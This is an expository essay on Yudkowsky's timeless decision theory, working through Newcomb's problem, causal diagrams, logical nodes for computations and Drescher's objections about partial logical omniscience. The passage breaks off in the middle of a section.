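# Logical dependence in timeless decision theory, and whether the outputs of computations can be treated as causes

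## Newcomb's problem, causal diagrams and timeless decision theory

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. In most versions, the agent works out what would probably happen under each possible action and takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average value of its outcomes. The disagreements are about what "would happen" means. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) treats a choice as the output of an abstract computation. An agent following timeless decision theory (TDT) weighs its options as if it controlled that output wherever the computation runs. If a second machine runs the same computation, the agent counts that machine's behaviour among the things that vary with its choice, although no signal passes between the two.

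The machines' outputs are logically dependent, meaning that supposing an output for one computation lets the agent infer something new about the output of the other. Timeless decision theory (TDT) requires this dependence to be reliable enough to guide a choice and regular enough to represent as an arrow in a causal diagram. Newcomb's problem, which gave rise to the theory, shows why such a dependence would be useful.

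### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. A Predictor with an excellent record sets out two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take box B alone or take both. The Predictor, which has already left, put the million in box B only if it predicted that the player would take box B alone.

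| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action that the player would be gladdest to learn they had taken. It weights each outcome by its probability given the action, p(outcome | action). Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, suppose a Predictor who is right 99% of the time. Taking only box B is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both boxes is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, so the evidential player takes only box B.

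Causal decision theory (CDT) judges a choice only by what the physical act causes. Nothing the player does now can change the contents of box B, so the probability that it is full is some number p whichever choice the player makes. Taking only box B has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is. A player who follows CDT therefore takes both and nearly always finds box B empty. Causal theorists know this, and answer that the Predictor has chosen to pay people for being irrational and that meeting such a Predictor doesn't make an agent less rational.

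Yudkowsky uses a case with the same surface features as Newcomb's problem to challenge EDT, which might seem good enough if Newcomb's problem were the only test. A gene makes people want to chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses, while gum itself protects the throat. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die; among everyone else, 8% of chewers and 11% of abstainers die. Chewing helps in both groups, but chewers are more likely to carry the gene, so a simple evidential reasoner treats chewing as bad news, abstains, and loses the protection.

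Nozick had asked those who take one box how the two cases differ, since in both the tempting action has the better result whatever the hidden fact is. Yudkowsky first answers that a causal reasoner who could make a binding promise before the Predictor looks would promise to take one box, because the promise would cause the Predictor to fill it. The same reasoner would see no point in promising to avoid gum, since no promise changes a gene. This suggests that the Predictor responds to the player's decision in some way that a gene does not, but it does not yet explain how a decision could matter after the Predictor has gone.

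### Causal diagrams

For an exact account of what an action affects, Yudkowsky turns to the causal diagrams of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A diagram consists of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop, and each arrow runs from a variable to something it directly affects. In Yudkowsky's example the season affects both the chance of rain and whether a sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery:

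- season → rain → wet pavement → slippery pavement
- season → sprinkler → wet pavement

Every variable has a rule that computes it from its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and from a background term, which stands for whatever the diagram leaves out. The probability of a complete state of affairs is then a product with one factor per variable:

p(season) × p(rain | season) × p(sprinkler | season) × p(wet | rain, sprinkler) × p(slippery | wet)

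In Yudkowsky's example, the probability of summer is 25%. In summer, the probability of no rain is 80% and the probability that the sprinkler is on is 30%. Under those conditions, the pavement has a 99% chance of being wet, and a wet pavement has an 80% chance of being slippery. Multiplying these figures gives a probability of a little under 5% that all five are true.

Much of the information in the diagram lies in which arrows are absent. No arrow runs straight from the season to the pavement, so rain and the sprinkler together *screen off* the season from the pavement. For someone who already knows that it is not raining and that the sprinkler is on, learning the season gives no further information about whether the pavement is wet. Observation can also create a dependence. Within a single season, rain and the sprinkler are independent, but once an observer has seen that the pavement is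 wet, learning that the sky is clear makes it more likely that the sprinkler is on.

All of this holds only if the background terms are independent of one another, a requirement known as the Markov condition. Yudkowsky gives an example in which this condition fails. Someone rolls a die, seals copies of the result in two envelopes, and sends one to Mongolia and the other to Neptune. At each place a colleague rolls another die and adds it to the number in the envelope. A diagram with only the two local dice and the two sums wrongly implies that the sums are independent. If the sum in Mongolia is 10, the envelopes must contain at least a 4, so the sum on Neptune cannot be 4. The sums are dependent because their background terms both include the number in the envelopes. Adding a variable for that number, with an arrow to each sum, corrects the diagram. Once the number is known, learning one sum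 gives no further information about the other.

A diagram also distinguishes observing a variable from setting it. Someone who sees a wet pavement should raise their estimate that it has rained, but someone who wets the pavement with a bucket should not. Pearl represents the second case by an intervention, written do(wet pavement = yes). The reasoner replaces the rule that normally computes wetness with the chosen value and recomputes only the variables downstream. In the product above, the factor p(wet | rain, sprinkler) drops out. The probability of slipperiness changes, while those of season, rain and sprinkler stay the same.

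EDT weights outcomes by p(outcome | action), while CDT weights them by p(outcome | do(action)). In a diagram of Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the player's state of mind at 7 a.m. to the Predictor's move, which determines the contents of box B, and another runs from that state of mind to the player's act at 8 a.m. A causal reasoner sets the act directly and cuts the arrow into it. Box B is not downstream of the act, so changing the act does not change the box's contents.

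Yudkowsky objects that the causal theorist uses two diagrams for one world. After watching a thousand games, a causal theorist who sees the next player take one box will confidently expect that box to contain a million dollars. When their own turn comes, they cut the arrow and treat the contents as unrelated to what they do. Yudkowsky also records the causal theorist's reply, which is that if some outside force that the Predictor knew nothing about pressed the button for one box, the player would go home with nothing. The causal theorist considers this the proper test of what the act does. The dispute is then about which variable a deliberating agent should imagine changing.

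### The timeless procedure

TDT moves the intervention from the act to the computation that produces it. Yudkowsky distinguishes a computation from an algorithm such as "multiply by X", whose output varies with its input. A computation, such as 678 × 987, is fully specified and has one fixed output. An agent's *decision computation* is also fully specified, including the agent's beliefs, its preferences and the problem it faces. Its output is fixed too, but the agent does not know that output until it has finished deliberating.

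A *logical node* is a variable in a causal diagram that stands for the unknown output of a fixed computation. Yudkowsky admits such nodes because two calculators set to the same sum will agree, and even after a complete inspection of both machines, we could still learn about one display by seeing the other.

In the August 2009 post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky summarized the theory in one instruction: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". The procedure is as follows.

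1. Draw a causal diagram of the situation that includes a logical node for the decision computation. Run arrows from the node to everything that carries out the computation or reliably reproduces its result.
2. Condition on the known initial state of the computation, including the agent's beliefs and preferences.
3. For each available action *a*, set the logical node to *a* by intervention, and recompute everything downstream of it.
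4. Calculate the expected utility of each resulting scenario, and output the action that scores highest.

If D is the logical node and s the initial state, the agent picks the value *a* for D that maximises the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of U(*o*) × P(*o* | do(D = *a*), s), where U(*o*) is how much the agent values *o*.

The formula refers to the computation that evaluates it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the agent needs only a variable that stands for the output, which it can have without knowing the variable's value, so the reference need not be circular. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, shows how to build a program that contains an accurate description of itself.

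The agent intervenes on the node because simply supposing an output and drawing every conclusion that follows can lead to a false conclusion. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, another 2009 post, gives a small example. An agent has several possible actions, including action 6, which is worth 6, and action 7, which is worth 7. It evaluates action 7 first, then reasons: "Suppose I choose action 6. I always choose the best, and I know of an option worth 7, so action 6 must be worth at least 7." Each step is sound, but the conclusion is false. An intervention blocks this inference by cutting the logical node off from whatever determines it. The agent can then work out what follows from the output without reasoning backwards to what must have been true for the computation to produce it.

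Step 2 deals with the gum. Yudkowsky's 2009 post treats the parallel case of a gene that causes both cancer and a taste for cigarettes. An agent's liking for cigarettes is part of the initial state of its computation, so an agent that knows its own preferences already has the evidence they provide about the gene. Choosing to smoke adds no further evidence, so the agent smokes. The philosopher Ellery Eells had earlier defended EDT with a similar argument, known as the tickle defence, but his version takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky concedes that TDT, as formulated in the post, does not cover agents that cannot observe their own preferences.

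### Why TDT takes one box

To make the Predictor less mysterious, Yudkowsky imagines a player, Andy, whose mind runs on a computer and can be copied exactly. The experimenters copy Andy at seven o'clock, run the copy through the whole game in an identical room, and fill box B only if the copy takes just that box. Andy himself chooses at eight. The diagram has a logical node for Andy's decision computation, with one arrow to the copy's choice and another to Andy's own. A third arrow runs from the copy's choice to box B.

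If Andy sets the node to "one box", the copy takes one box, the experimenters fill box B, and Andy collects $1,000,000. If he sets it to "both boxes", the copy takes both, box B stays empty, and Andy collects $1,000. The first output is better, so the computation returns it in both the copy's room and Andy's. With a Predictor who is right only 99% of the time, the same steps give expected payoffs of $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. EDT produced the same figures, but this agent reaches them by keeping only the correlation that runs through its own computation.

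Both choices lie downstream of the computation's node and neither causes the other, so Andy need not believe that his act at eight affects what happened at seven. He only refuses to imagine a world in which one computation gives two different results. A causal reasoner imagines such a world when evaluating the choice to take one box while holding the contents fixed.

An agent can take one box without a logical node, however. *Decision theory*, a September 2009 post on the forum LessWrong, compares three places where an agent might intervene. An agent that intervenes on its act takes both boxes. One that intervenes on its "innards", the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions, takes one box, because the Predictor scanned that circuitry and the scan is an ordinary physical effect of it. An agent that intervenes on the output of its algorithm also takes one box.

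The second and third agents choose differently when nobody scans anyone. Suppose that two players who reason identically sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, both receive $1,000,000 if they cooperate and $1,000 if they defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the other player nothing. Neither player's circuitry physically affects the other's, so the agent that intervenes on its circuitry treats the other player's choice as settled and defects. The agent that intervenes on the output cooperates only because changing the output changes both choices through the logical arrow.

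### From TDT to functional decision theory

Yudkowsky sketched TDT in posts in 2009 and set it out in full in a 2010 paper, where he postponed the formal algorithm in order to add further steps. Meanwhile, Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, had proposed updateless decision theory, in which the agent never revises its weighting of possible worlds in response to what it observes. Yudkowsky and Soares drew on both theories when they presented functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017. FDT still intervenes on the logical node, which is now a variable for the output of the agent's decision function, but it handles observations differently. When an FDT agent learns something new, it switches to the variable for its function's output on that new input, whereas a causal reasoner would update the rest of the diagram. Yudkowsky and Soares also renamed the relation between systems that compute the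 same function *subjunctive dependence*.

The new name did not solve an old problem. In the *Ingredients* post, Yudkowsky had admitted that TDT lacked a full account of how to draw the diagram when computations depend on other computations, correlate with them uncertainly, or reason about them without running them. He added, fairly, that causal decision theorists had usually taken their own counterfactuals as given. But Pearl had already explained in *Causality* (2000) how to work out the arrows for physical causes from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that no such method exists for the wider relation FDT uses, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. FDT takes a finished diagram as one of its inputs.

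The diagram for Andy and his copy is easy to draw because the two run the same computation, but most pairs of computations aren't identical. If we draw an arrow wherever one output permits an inference about another, the relation is too strong, and an agent may conclude that it controls facts beyond its reach. Limiting arrows to exact copies makes the relation too weak, since it excludes the ordinary Predictor, who works from a rough model. The direction of the arrows is also hard to establish. We can wet a pavement and check whether rain follows, but we can't change the result of 678 × 987 and see what else changes. The theory therefore has to explain what makes one computation's output depend on another's, and whether that relation behaves like causation.

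## Why an unknown calculation is given a node in a causal diagram

The simplest case of logical dependence is two machines running the same computation. Yudkowsky uses this case to argue that a causal diagram needs a logical node whenever an observer is unsure what a calculation will return and more than one machine will run it. He relies on the rules for causal diagrams and assumes nothing about how anyone should choose, so a player who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem can also accept the argument.

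### Two calculators and one product

Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, will each compute 678 × 987 and show the result at five o'clock on the same Tuesday, too close together in time for light to travel between them. An observer has already inspected every transistor in both machines and confirmed that each will multiply these numbers correctly. The observer has not done the multiplication, but a trustworthy source has told them that the answer is either 669186 or 669168.

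1. The observer can assign a probability to the unknown result of a fixed calculation. Here each candidate gets 50%.
2. Neither display affects the other.
3. When neither of two variables affects the other, knowing all their common causes makes them independent, provided that nobody has observed a common effect.
4. The observer knows the complete physical state of both calculators, and nothing else physical could link the displays.
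5. The observer still expects the two displays to agree, without knowing what they will show.

If the displays shared only physical causes, they would now be independent, but the observer's expectation shows that they are not. Yudkowsky concludes that the diagram lacks a common cause that this observer could not discover by inspecting the machines. He adds the unknown result of 678 × 987 as that cause.

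Some statisticians would reject the opening premise, because the product is a fixed number and, in their view, a fixed number has no probability. Yudkowsky replies that a die roll already written down and sealed in an envelope is fixed as well. He also flipped a coin to decide which of the two candidates to list first, so even someone who refuses to give "the answer is 669186" a probability might give 50% to "the answer is the number listed first". His strongest reply is that people have to act on this kind of uncertainty. Suppose that someone must accept one of two gambles. In one, they die if the product is 669186. In the other, they die unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row, which gives them a 15/16 chance of dying. A sensible person who has no time to multiply takes the gamble on the product, and so treats its result much as they would treat a coin toss. (The product is in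 fact 669186, so the gamble would kill them, but it was still the better choice on what they knew.)

The rule about common causes comes from the Markov condition, and the sealed envelopes in the earlier example satisfy it. Someone who has fully inspected the envelope and the die in Mongolia may still be unable to predict how the die will land, but news from Neptune won't improve the prediction. With calculators, news from Neptune is enough to predict the result in Mongolia, however thoroughly the observer has inspected the machine there, so complete physical knowledge does not screen off outside information about the calculation.

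The repaired diagram has these arrows:

- factory → calculator in Mongolia → display in Mongolia
- factory → calculator on Neptune → display on Neptune
- result of 678 × 987 → display in Mongolia
- result of 678 × 987 → display on Neptune

The factory accounts for the two machines being built alike. It cannot account for the remaining dependence, because an observer who has inspected both machines learns nothing more about them from where they were made. Without the logical node, the diagram therefore implies

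P(M, N | states) = P(M | states) × P(N | states),

where M and N are the numbers on the two displays and "states" means everything the inspection revealed. Each display has a 50% chance of showing 669186, so the chance that both do comes out at 25%. With the logical node, the observer adds up the possible results *r* of the multiplication instead:

P(M, N | states) = the sum over *r* of P(*r*) × P(M | *r*, states) × P(N | *r*, states).

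Reliable calculators show whatever *r* is, so both displays show 669186 with a probability of 50%.

| Mongolia shows | Neptune shows | Without the logical node | With the logical node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 669186 | 669186 | 25% | 50% |
| 669186 | 669168 | 25% | 0% |
| 669168 | 669186 | 25% | 0% |
| 669168 | 669168 | 25% | 50% |

Yudkowsky uses bets to show how the two diagrams differ. A ticket that pays $10 if the Mongolian display shows 669186 is worth $5 on either diagram. But a ticket that pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669186 and Neptune shows 669168 is worth $25 on the diagram without the logical node and nothing on the diagram with it. Yudkowsky expects that nobody would pay even ten cents for this ticket. Another ticket costs $2 and pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669186 or Neptune shows 669168. Since the displays agree, one of these must happen, and the buyer is certain to gain ten cents.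 Someone using the diagram without the node would give the ticket a 75% chance of paying, value it at about $1.58, and turn it down.

### Calculators that make mistakes

The diagram needs a separate node for the product when calculators can make mistakes. If two calculators were perfect, their displays would always match, and an observer could more simply treat both as a single variable. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes three calculators with a small random fault that work out 123 × 456. Two show 56,088 and the third shows 56,086. Because the displays can differ, they can't be treated as a single variable, and an observer would treat them as evidence about the product that all three were computing.

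Suppose three calculators show 17, 17 and 18 for the same sum. The observer knew beforehand that the answer was either 17 or 18 and thought the two equally likely. Each calculator shows the wrong one of the two 10% of the time, and the faults are independent.

- If the answer is 17, two machines are right and one is wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081.
- If the answer is 18, two are wrong and one is right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009.

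The two candidates were equally likely at first, so the probability that the answer is 17 is 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.009), or 90%. The observer can then predict a fourth machine. It will show 17 if the answer is 17 and it works, or if the answer is 18 and it fails, so the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If the diagram had no shared variable, the fourth machine's probability of showing 17 would stay at 50% whatever the first three showed.

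If the observer then learns for certain that the answer is 17, the dependence between the machines disappears, so an error in one is no longer evidence about whether another will go wrong. People reason the same way about several thermometers in one room, whose readings differ but all depend on the temperature. This reasoning assumes that the machines' faults are unrelated. A defect built into every machine at the factory would be a further common cause, and the diagram would need arrows from the factory to the machines to represent it.

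### "Causelike" uncertainty

Yudkowsky claims only that our uncertainty about a computation "exhibits causelike behavior", because it follows the same rules of inference and screening off as our uncertainty about physical causes. He warns against reading the repaired diagram literally, as if an abstract number reached into the physical world and lit up two screens. Giving a computation a node doesn't imply that computations exist Platonically, apart from physical things. He points out that "calculator" isn't a term of fundamental physics either, yet a diagram with a variable for a calculator can still yield good predictions.

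People observe a logical node only indirectly. They learn the result of a multiplication from a physical process that they believe tracks it, such as a calculator's display, pencilled figures or the workings of their own brain. If the observer takes out a pocket calculator and reads 669186, that result becomes more probable at the node, and therefore on both distant displays. Any remaining doubt, such as whether stray radiation has struck one of the circuits, is separate for each machine.

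The disclaimer makes the node easier to accept, but it also ties the node to a particular reasoner. Someone who knew every logical consequence of their beliefs would know the product after inspecting either machine, and would have no dependence left to explain. Rain, by contrast, wets the pavement even when the observer already knows the weather. For reasoners who do need the node, Yudkowsky gives no rule for assigning probabilities to results that nobody has calculated yet, and suggests for the time being that one "ask a human mathematician". The bets establish only that uncertainty about a product behaves like uncertainty about a cause, which is a weaker claim than that the product is a cause.

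### What the shared variable leaves open

Any accurate model of the observer's beliefs must connect the two displays, but a logical node is not the only way to do this. Pearl's notation also allows a dashed arc between two variables whose background terms are correlated, and a dashed arc between the displays would record their agreement without explaining it. In his discussion of the sealed envelopes, Yudkowsky objects that with such an arc the probability of the whole diagram no longer breaks down into one factor per variable, and that an unexplained correlation is a sign of an incomplete model. If two distant coins landed the same way a thousand times in a row, nobody would accept that they just happened to be correlated. This is a good reason to look for a third variable, and the multiplication is the obvious candidate. But a reasoner who used the dashed arc with the same joint probabilities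 would place the same bets.

The correlation does not fix the direction of the arrows either. Let R stand for the result of the multiplication. Yudkowsky's diagram is a fork, M ← R → N, in which the result determines both displays. A chain, M → R → N, would have the Mongolian display determine the result and the result determine the display on Neptune. In each diagram the displays are dependent until the observer knows R and independent afterwards. The two diagrams factor the probabilities like this:

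- fork: P(R) × P(M | R) × P(N | R)
- chain: P(M) × P(R | M) × P(N | R)

P(R) × P(M | R) and P(M) × P(R | M) are always equal, because both are the probability of R and M together. When the states of the machines are already known, no pattern of agreement between the displays could be evidence for one diagram over the other.

The chain is still absurd, because it implies that changing the number on the Mongolian screen would change both the product of 678 and 987 and the calculator on Neptune. If someone taped a false number over the screen, neither would change. When he discusses the gene that makes people chew gum, Yudkowsky gives a general reason for leaving out arrows from physical facts to the results of computations. He argues that a gene can affect which computation a person's brain carries out, but not what that computation returns. For calculators, this settles the direction of the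 arrows, although the evidence comes from knowing how calculators work, not from the fact that they agree. The argument doesn't help with an arrow between two mathematical facts, since nobody can tamper with either.

Intervening on the logical node goes further beyond the evidence. In the envelope case, someone could have turned the die to a four before the copies went out, and both sums would have changed. The arrows from the envelope's number to the sums therefore describe something a person could do. Nobody can change a product in this way. We can write do(R = 669168) and recompute the displays, but we can't check the answer by experiment.

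Even if we allowed an intervention on the product, the calculator example could not show how intervening differs from observing. An intervention removes the arrows into a node, and the product has none in Yudkowsky's diagram. An observer would therefore draw the same conclusions about both displays whether she learned that the product is 669168 or set it to that value.

For two calculators that agree, setting an output and observing it give the same result, so their agreement gives us no reason to prefer setting it. The two differ for a decision computation, because TDT treats the computation's initial state as a parent of its output. Setting the output cuts the arrow between them, which stops the agent from inferring that action 6 must be worth at least 7.

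### From calculators to decisions

Yudkowsky argues separately that the agent's own decision should be in the diagram as a variable with causes. A variable with no incoming arrows can still have causes. In the sprinkler diagram, no arrows lead into the season, although seasons result from the Earth's tilt and orbit. We can leave those causes out because they affect the pavement only through the season. An experimenter's decisions also have causes, although Pearl's interventions can make them seem to come from nowhere by cutting every arrow into the variable that the experimenter sets. We can leave out the causes of a decision only if they are connected to the rest of the diagram solely through that decision.

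Human decisions often fail this condition. Someone testing whether wetting the pavement affects the weather might keep putting off the test until the rain stops, and then find that wet pavements seem to bring clear skies. Medical researchers avoid this error by flipping a coin to decide which patients receive a treatment. The coin's fall also has physical causes, but they are unrelated to the patients' health. A computer's pseudo-random sequence works equally well, even though its starting value determines every digit. It stops working if an earlier trial used the same sequence to assign a different drug to the same patients, because the two assignments then match.

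Yudkowsky infers that an agent sometimes has to model the causes of its own decision, such as when the same decision computation is run a second time. In his example, experimenters copy Andy at seven o'clock, so Andy's state at that time is a physical common cause of his choice and the copy's. An observer could examine that state completely and still not know what Andy will do, since finding out might take as much computing as running him, but would expect Andy and the copy to do the same thing. Knowing the state at seven therefore doesn't screen off one choice from the other, just as inspecting the calculators didn't screen off one display from the other. The diagram needs a logical node for Andy's decision computation, with arrows to both choices.

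Andy and the observer can both use this diagram. If either gives a 60% probability to Andy's taking only box B, they should give the same probability to the box's being full. This is a claim about what to believe, and Yudkowsky emphasises that one can use the diagram to work out probabilities without following TDT. The recommended choice depends on which node Andy intervenes on, even when his beliefs and the arrows stay the same. Suppose he starts with the 60% estimate. If he intervenes on his act at eight, the copy's choice keeps its old probability, so taking only box B is worth 0.6 × $1,000,000, or $600,000, and taking both is worth $601,000. If he intervenes on the logical node, the copy's choice changes along with his own, so taking only box B is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000.

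TDT therefore also needs the premise that Andy decides the output of his computation rather than the act of the Andy who chooses at eight. The calculator example does not support this premise, because calculators don't decide anything. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* introduces it in a single sentence. After arguing that diagrams contain nodes for the results of computations, Yudkowsky goes on to "construe" the agent's hypothetical choices as changes to such a node. This is a proposed way to understand "if I took one box", and a causal theorist can reject it while accepting every arrow in the diagram.

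In 2009, Gary Drescher, whose comment prompted *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, wondered whether TDT was simply postulating its favoured answer to Newcomb's problem when it stipulated that changing one instance of a computation changes the others. Yudkowsky replied by extending his reasoning about two calculators to the Predictor. Suppose the player has read their own program and the Predictor's, neither party's act causes the other's, and the two acts are still correlated. The acts must then have an unobserved common ancestor, which he says we "can (must?)" take to be the output of the player's computation. He invited readers to offer another causal diagram that fits the same facts.

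The reply answers half of Drescher's question. If the Predictor runs the player's own program, the case for a shared parent is as good as it was for the calculators, though it needs more argument if the Predictor works from a rough model. But Drescher also asked about changing the shared parent, and an agent can't work out from a correlation which variable to change. Yudkowsky supports changing the parent by refusing to imagine one computation giving two different results. This does favour the logical node, but it is a principle about which hypothetical worlds an agent should use, and it isn't part of the two-calculator argument.

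Experience cannot easily settle the question either. Yudkowsky calls evidential, causal and timeless decision theory all unfalsifiable, because they disagree about the consequences of actions that the agent does not take. In the discussion below the 2009 post, Drescher suggested stating the disagreement explicitly. Given an agent's physical act, we can ask what would be true "if-causally", counting only what the act itself brings about, or "if-timelessly", counting everything downstream of the computation behind the act, wherever it runs. Both evaluations are well defined once the diagram is complete, and Drescher wanted a criterion for which one an agent ought to use, and a reason for using it.

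## How much logic the agent may know

The calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune run the same multiplication, so their results clearly match. TDT must also handle computations that differ from the agent's own, such as a predictor's shortcut for predicting what the agent will do. Drescher asked Yudkowsky when such a computation counts as dependent on the agent's, and published the answer in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, a 2010 post on LessWrong.

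### Yudkowsky's definition

Let C be the agent's decision computation and D some other computation. In Yudkowsky's answer, D depends on C if supposing one output or another for C sometimes tells us something new about what D returns, given our "current state of non-omniscient logical knowledge". If K stands for the logical and mathematical facts that the agent has accepted so far, we can write the definition like this:

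D depends on C, given K, if there is an output *c* that K does not rule out for C, and the agent can use K and C = *c* together to infer something about D's output that it cannot infer from K alone.

In the convenient case, each output that C might still have determines D's output exactly, so the agent has a function *f* such that D = *f*(C) and can recompute D whenever it sets C. When C's output does not determine D's exactly, Yudkowsky suggests using a probability distribution over D. D then depends on C if P(D = *d* | C = *c*, K) differs from P(D = *d* | K) for some *c* and *d*.

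The facts the agent infers must be new to it. If it already knows that D returns 5, it can say what D returns under any supposition about C, but the supposition adds no information about D.

"Can infer" needs a limit too. A reasoner with unlimited time could derive every product from the rules of arithmetic, and would know the output of every computation that finishes. Yudkowsky's answer doesn't give one. The simplest limit would be a number of steps *n*, so that the agent can infer whatever it can derive from K in *n* steps or fewer.

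### One sum at three levels of knowledge

Yudkowsky retells the story of the young Gauss, whose teacher told him to add the numbers from 1 to 100 and who saw at once that the answer was 5050. A fast computation can reproduce the result of a slow one. In a larger version, computation C adds the whole numbers from 1 to 678 one at a time, and computation D multiplies 339 by 679. Both must return 230,181, because pairing the first number with the last, the second with the second to last, and so on gives 339 pairs that each add up to 679.

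A reliable source tells three pupils that C returns either 230,181 or 230,118, and that D also returns one of these two numbers. The source doesn't mention that the results match.

- Anna has not noticed the pairing. If she supposes that C returns 230,118, she still gives D a 50% chance of returning it, so she finds no dependence.
- Ben understands the pairing but has not done the multiplication. If he supposes that C returns 230,118, he can infer that D does too. He finds complete dependence.
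- Clara understands the pairing and has done the multiplication. Supposing that C returns 230,181 tells her nothing new, and supposing that it returns 230,118 contradicts what she knows. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so she could infer that D returns 230,118, or 230,181, or 7.

| | What the pupil knows | Probability that C and D both return 230,118 | Probability that D returns 230,118, supposing that C does |
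|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | neither the link nor the results | 25% | 50% |
| Ben | the link | 50% | 100% |
| Clara | the link and the results | 0% | undefined |

The last entry is undefined because a conditional probability is the probability that both statements are true divided by the probability that the supposed one is true, and for Clara both probabilities are 0.

TDT requires an agent who, like Ben, knows enough logic to see the link but not enough to know the result. This is *partial logical omniscience*, or knowing some but not all of the logical consequences of one's beliefs. The definition presupposes it, since Yudkowsky's answer is limited to outputs for C that are "not yet known to be impossible". Drescher's post gives the example that mathematicians knew the Taniyama conjecture implied Fermat's Last Theorem before they knew whether the conjecture was true. They found this implication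 informative in a way that "2 = 1 implies Fermat's Last Theorem" is not, although both are valid.

Which facts the agent knows matters more than how many it knows. Ben could know far more mathematics than Clara and still find a dependence if he hadn't worked out this product. A reasoner can also reach Clara's position without passing through Ben's. Multiplying two three-digit numbers may take less effort than discovering the pairing, and a pupil who multiplied first and then noticed the pairing would never find that D depends on C. An agent facing a predictor is better placed to find a dependence, because recognising its own program in the predictor's machine usually takes less work than running the program to the end.

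### Visibly impossible worlds

A limited reasoner may have to consider situations that are logically impossible. Yudkowsky, citing the philosopher Max Cresswell, calls these "impossible possible worlds" and distinguishes them by what the reasoner knows. Before anyone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, a mathematician could reason coherently about a world in which it was false. Someone who has the proof and still supposes the theorem false can readily derive a contradiction, and from that any statement at all. Yudkowsky thinks a reasoner should never use a world that has become visibly impossible in this way to evaluate a choice.

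Yudkowsky applies this rule to Bob, a causal theorist who plays after the experimenters have copied him and run the copy. Bob reasons that the box is already empty, so taking it alone would leave him with nothing. He is imagining a world in which the copy took both boxes and he takes only one, although he knows that they run the same computation. Yudkowsky considers this no better than imagining that 678 × 987 is 669186 in Mongolia and 669168 on Neptune.

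He makes the same complaint about evidential reasoning in a version of the gum problem where all carriers of the gene run the same computation, which returns "chew". A carrier who thinks "if only I had avoided gum, I would probably not have the gene" is imagining that this computation returns "avoid" in their own head and "chew" in every other carrier's.

TDT agents also imagine impossible worlds. The decision computation has only one output, so a player who is going to take one box considers an impossible world when she works out what would happen if she took both. Yudkowsky concedes this. He claims only that causal agents imagine worlds they could know to be impossible, while TDT agents imagine worlds they do not yet know to be impossible.

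A causal theorist has a good reply. Yudkowsky's rule concerns "faithful, reliable" runs of a computation. When Bob sets his act by intervention, he cuts the arrow from his computation to the act, so the act he imagines is not the result of a faithful run. He can suppose without contradiction that his computation returned "both", as the copy's did, and that something then pushed his hand towards one box. Still, Yudkowsky's argument shows that choosing this way has a drawback, since Bob has to evaluate an option as if he would take it only through a malfunction, even though he expects none.

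### Merging equivalent computations

Yudkowsky merges nodes to keep visible contradictions out of the diagram. If statement A implies statement B, it would be foolish to give B a lower probability than A. If not-A also implies not-B, the two must have the same probability, and one logical node can represent both. Ben can therefore use a single node for the long addition and the short multiplication, with arrows to every machine that performs either.

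The rule also covers a predictor who skips steps of Andy's reasoning that provably don't affect his answer. The predictor finishes sooner than Andy, but anyone who knows that the two computations return the same answer can see that a world in which their answers differ is impossible.

In the discussion below Drescher's post, a commenter pointed out that causal modellers already do something similar. To compare an actual world with a hypothetical one, they draw a copy of the diagram for each and merge the parts that are provably the same. The commenter wondered what this had to do with logic. Logic matters because Ben merges two different procedures when he has proved that their results agree, whereas a causal modeller merges two copies because they have the same mechanism and the same inputs. Ben therefore has to merge more as he proves more.

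A logically omniscient reasoner would merge too many computations into one node. Suppose that Andy's computation returns 1, meaning "take only box B". Another program returns 1 if 678 × 987 is even and 0 if it is odd. The product is even, so this program also returns 1. An omniscient reasoner knows that Andy's computation returns 1 if and only if the other program does, because "if and only if" holds between any two true statements. The merging rule then combines these two computations, and every other computation that returns 1, into a single node. A reasoner who set this node to 0, to see what would happen if Andy took both boxes, would conclude that 678 × 987 is odd.

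The definition of dependence gives the opposite result. An omniscient reasoner learns nothing new about D by supposing an output for C, so it finds no dependence anywhere. The two rules are compatible only for a reasoner who knows less.

Limited agents can make the same mistake with any two computations whose outputs they have already learned. Merging the two is safe only if the agent has some way of knowing that the outputs match other than having seen them both. Yudkowsky suggested a similar restriction in the discussion of Drescher's post. He distinguished analysing two programs and finding that they must agree from hearing that they agree from someone who has run them.

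### Objections to relying on ignorance

Drescher objected that the definition lets an agent draw inferences through facts it should not use, and described a choice that seems to control a digit of pi. The role of K causes further problems even when every inference is sound.

One consequence is that dependence becomes partly a fact about the agent's ignorance. Suppose the predictor runs Andy's own program, written in a language Andy can't read. Andy finds no dependence, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. It seems natural to say that the predictor's move did depend on Andy's computation and that he failed to notice.

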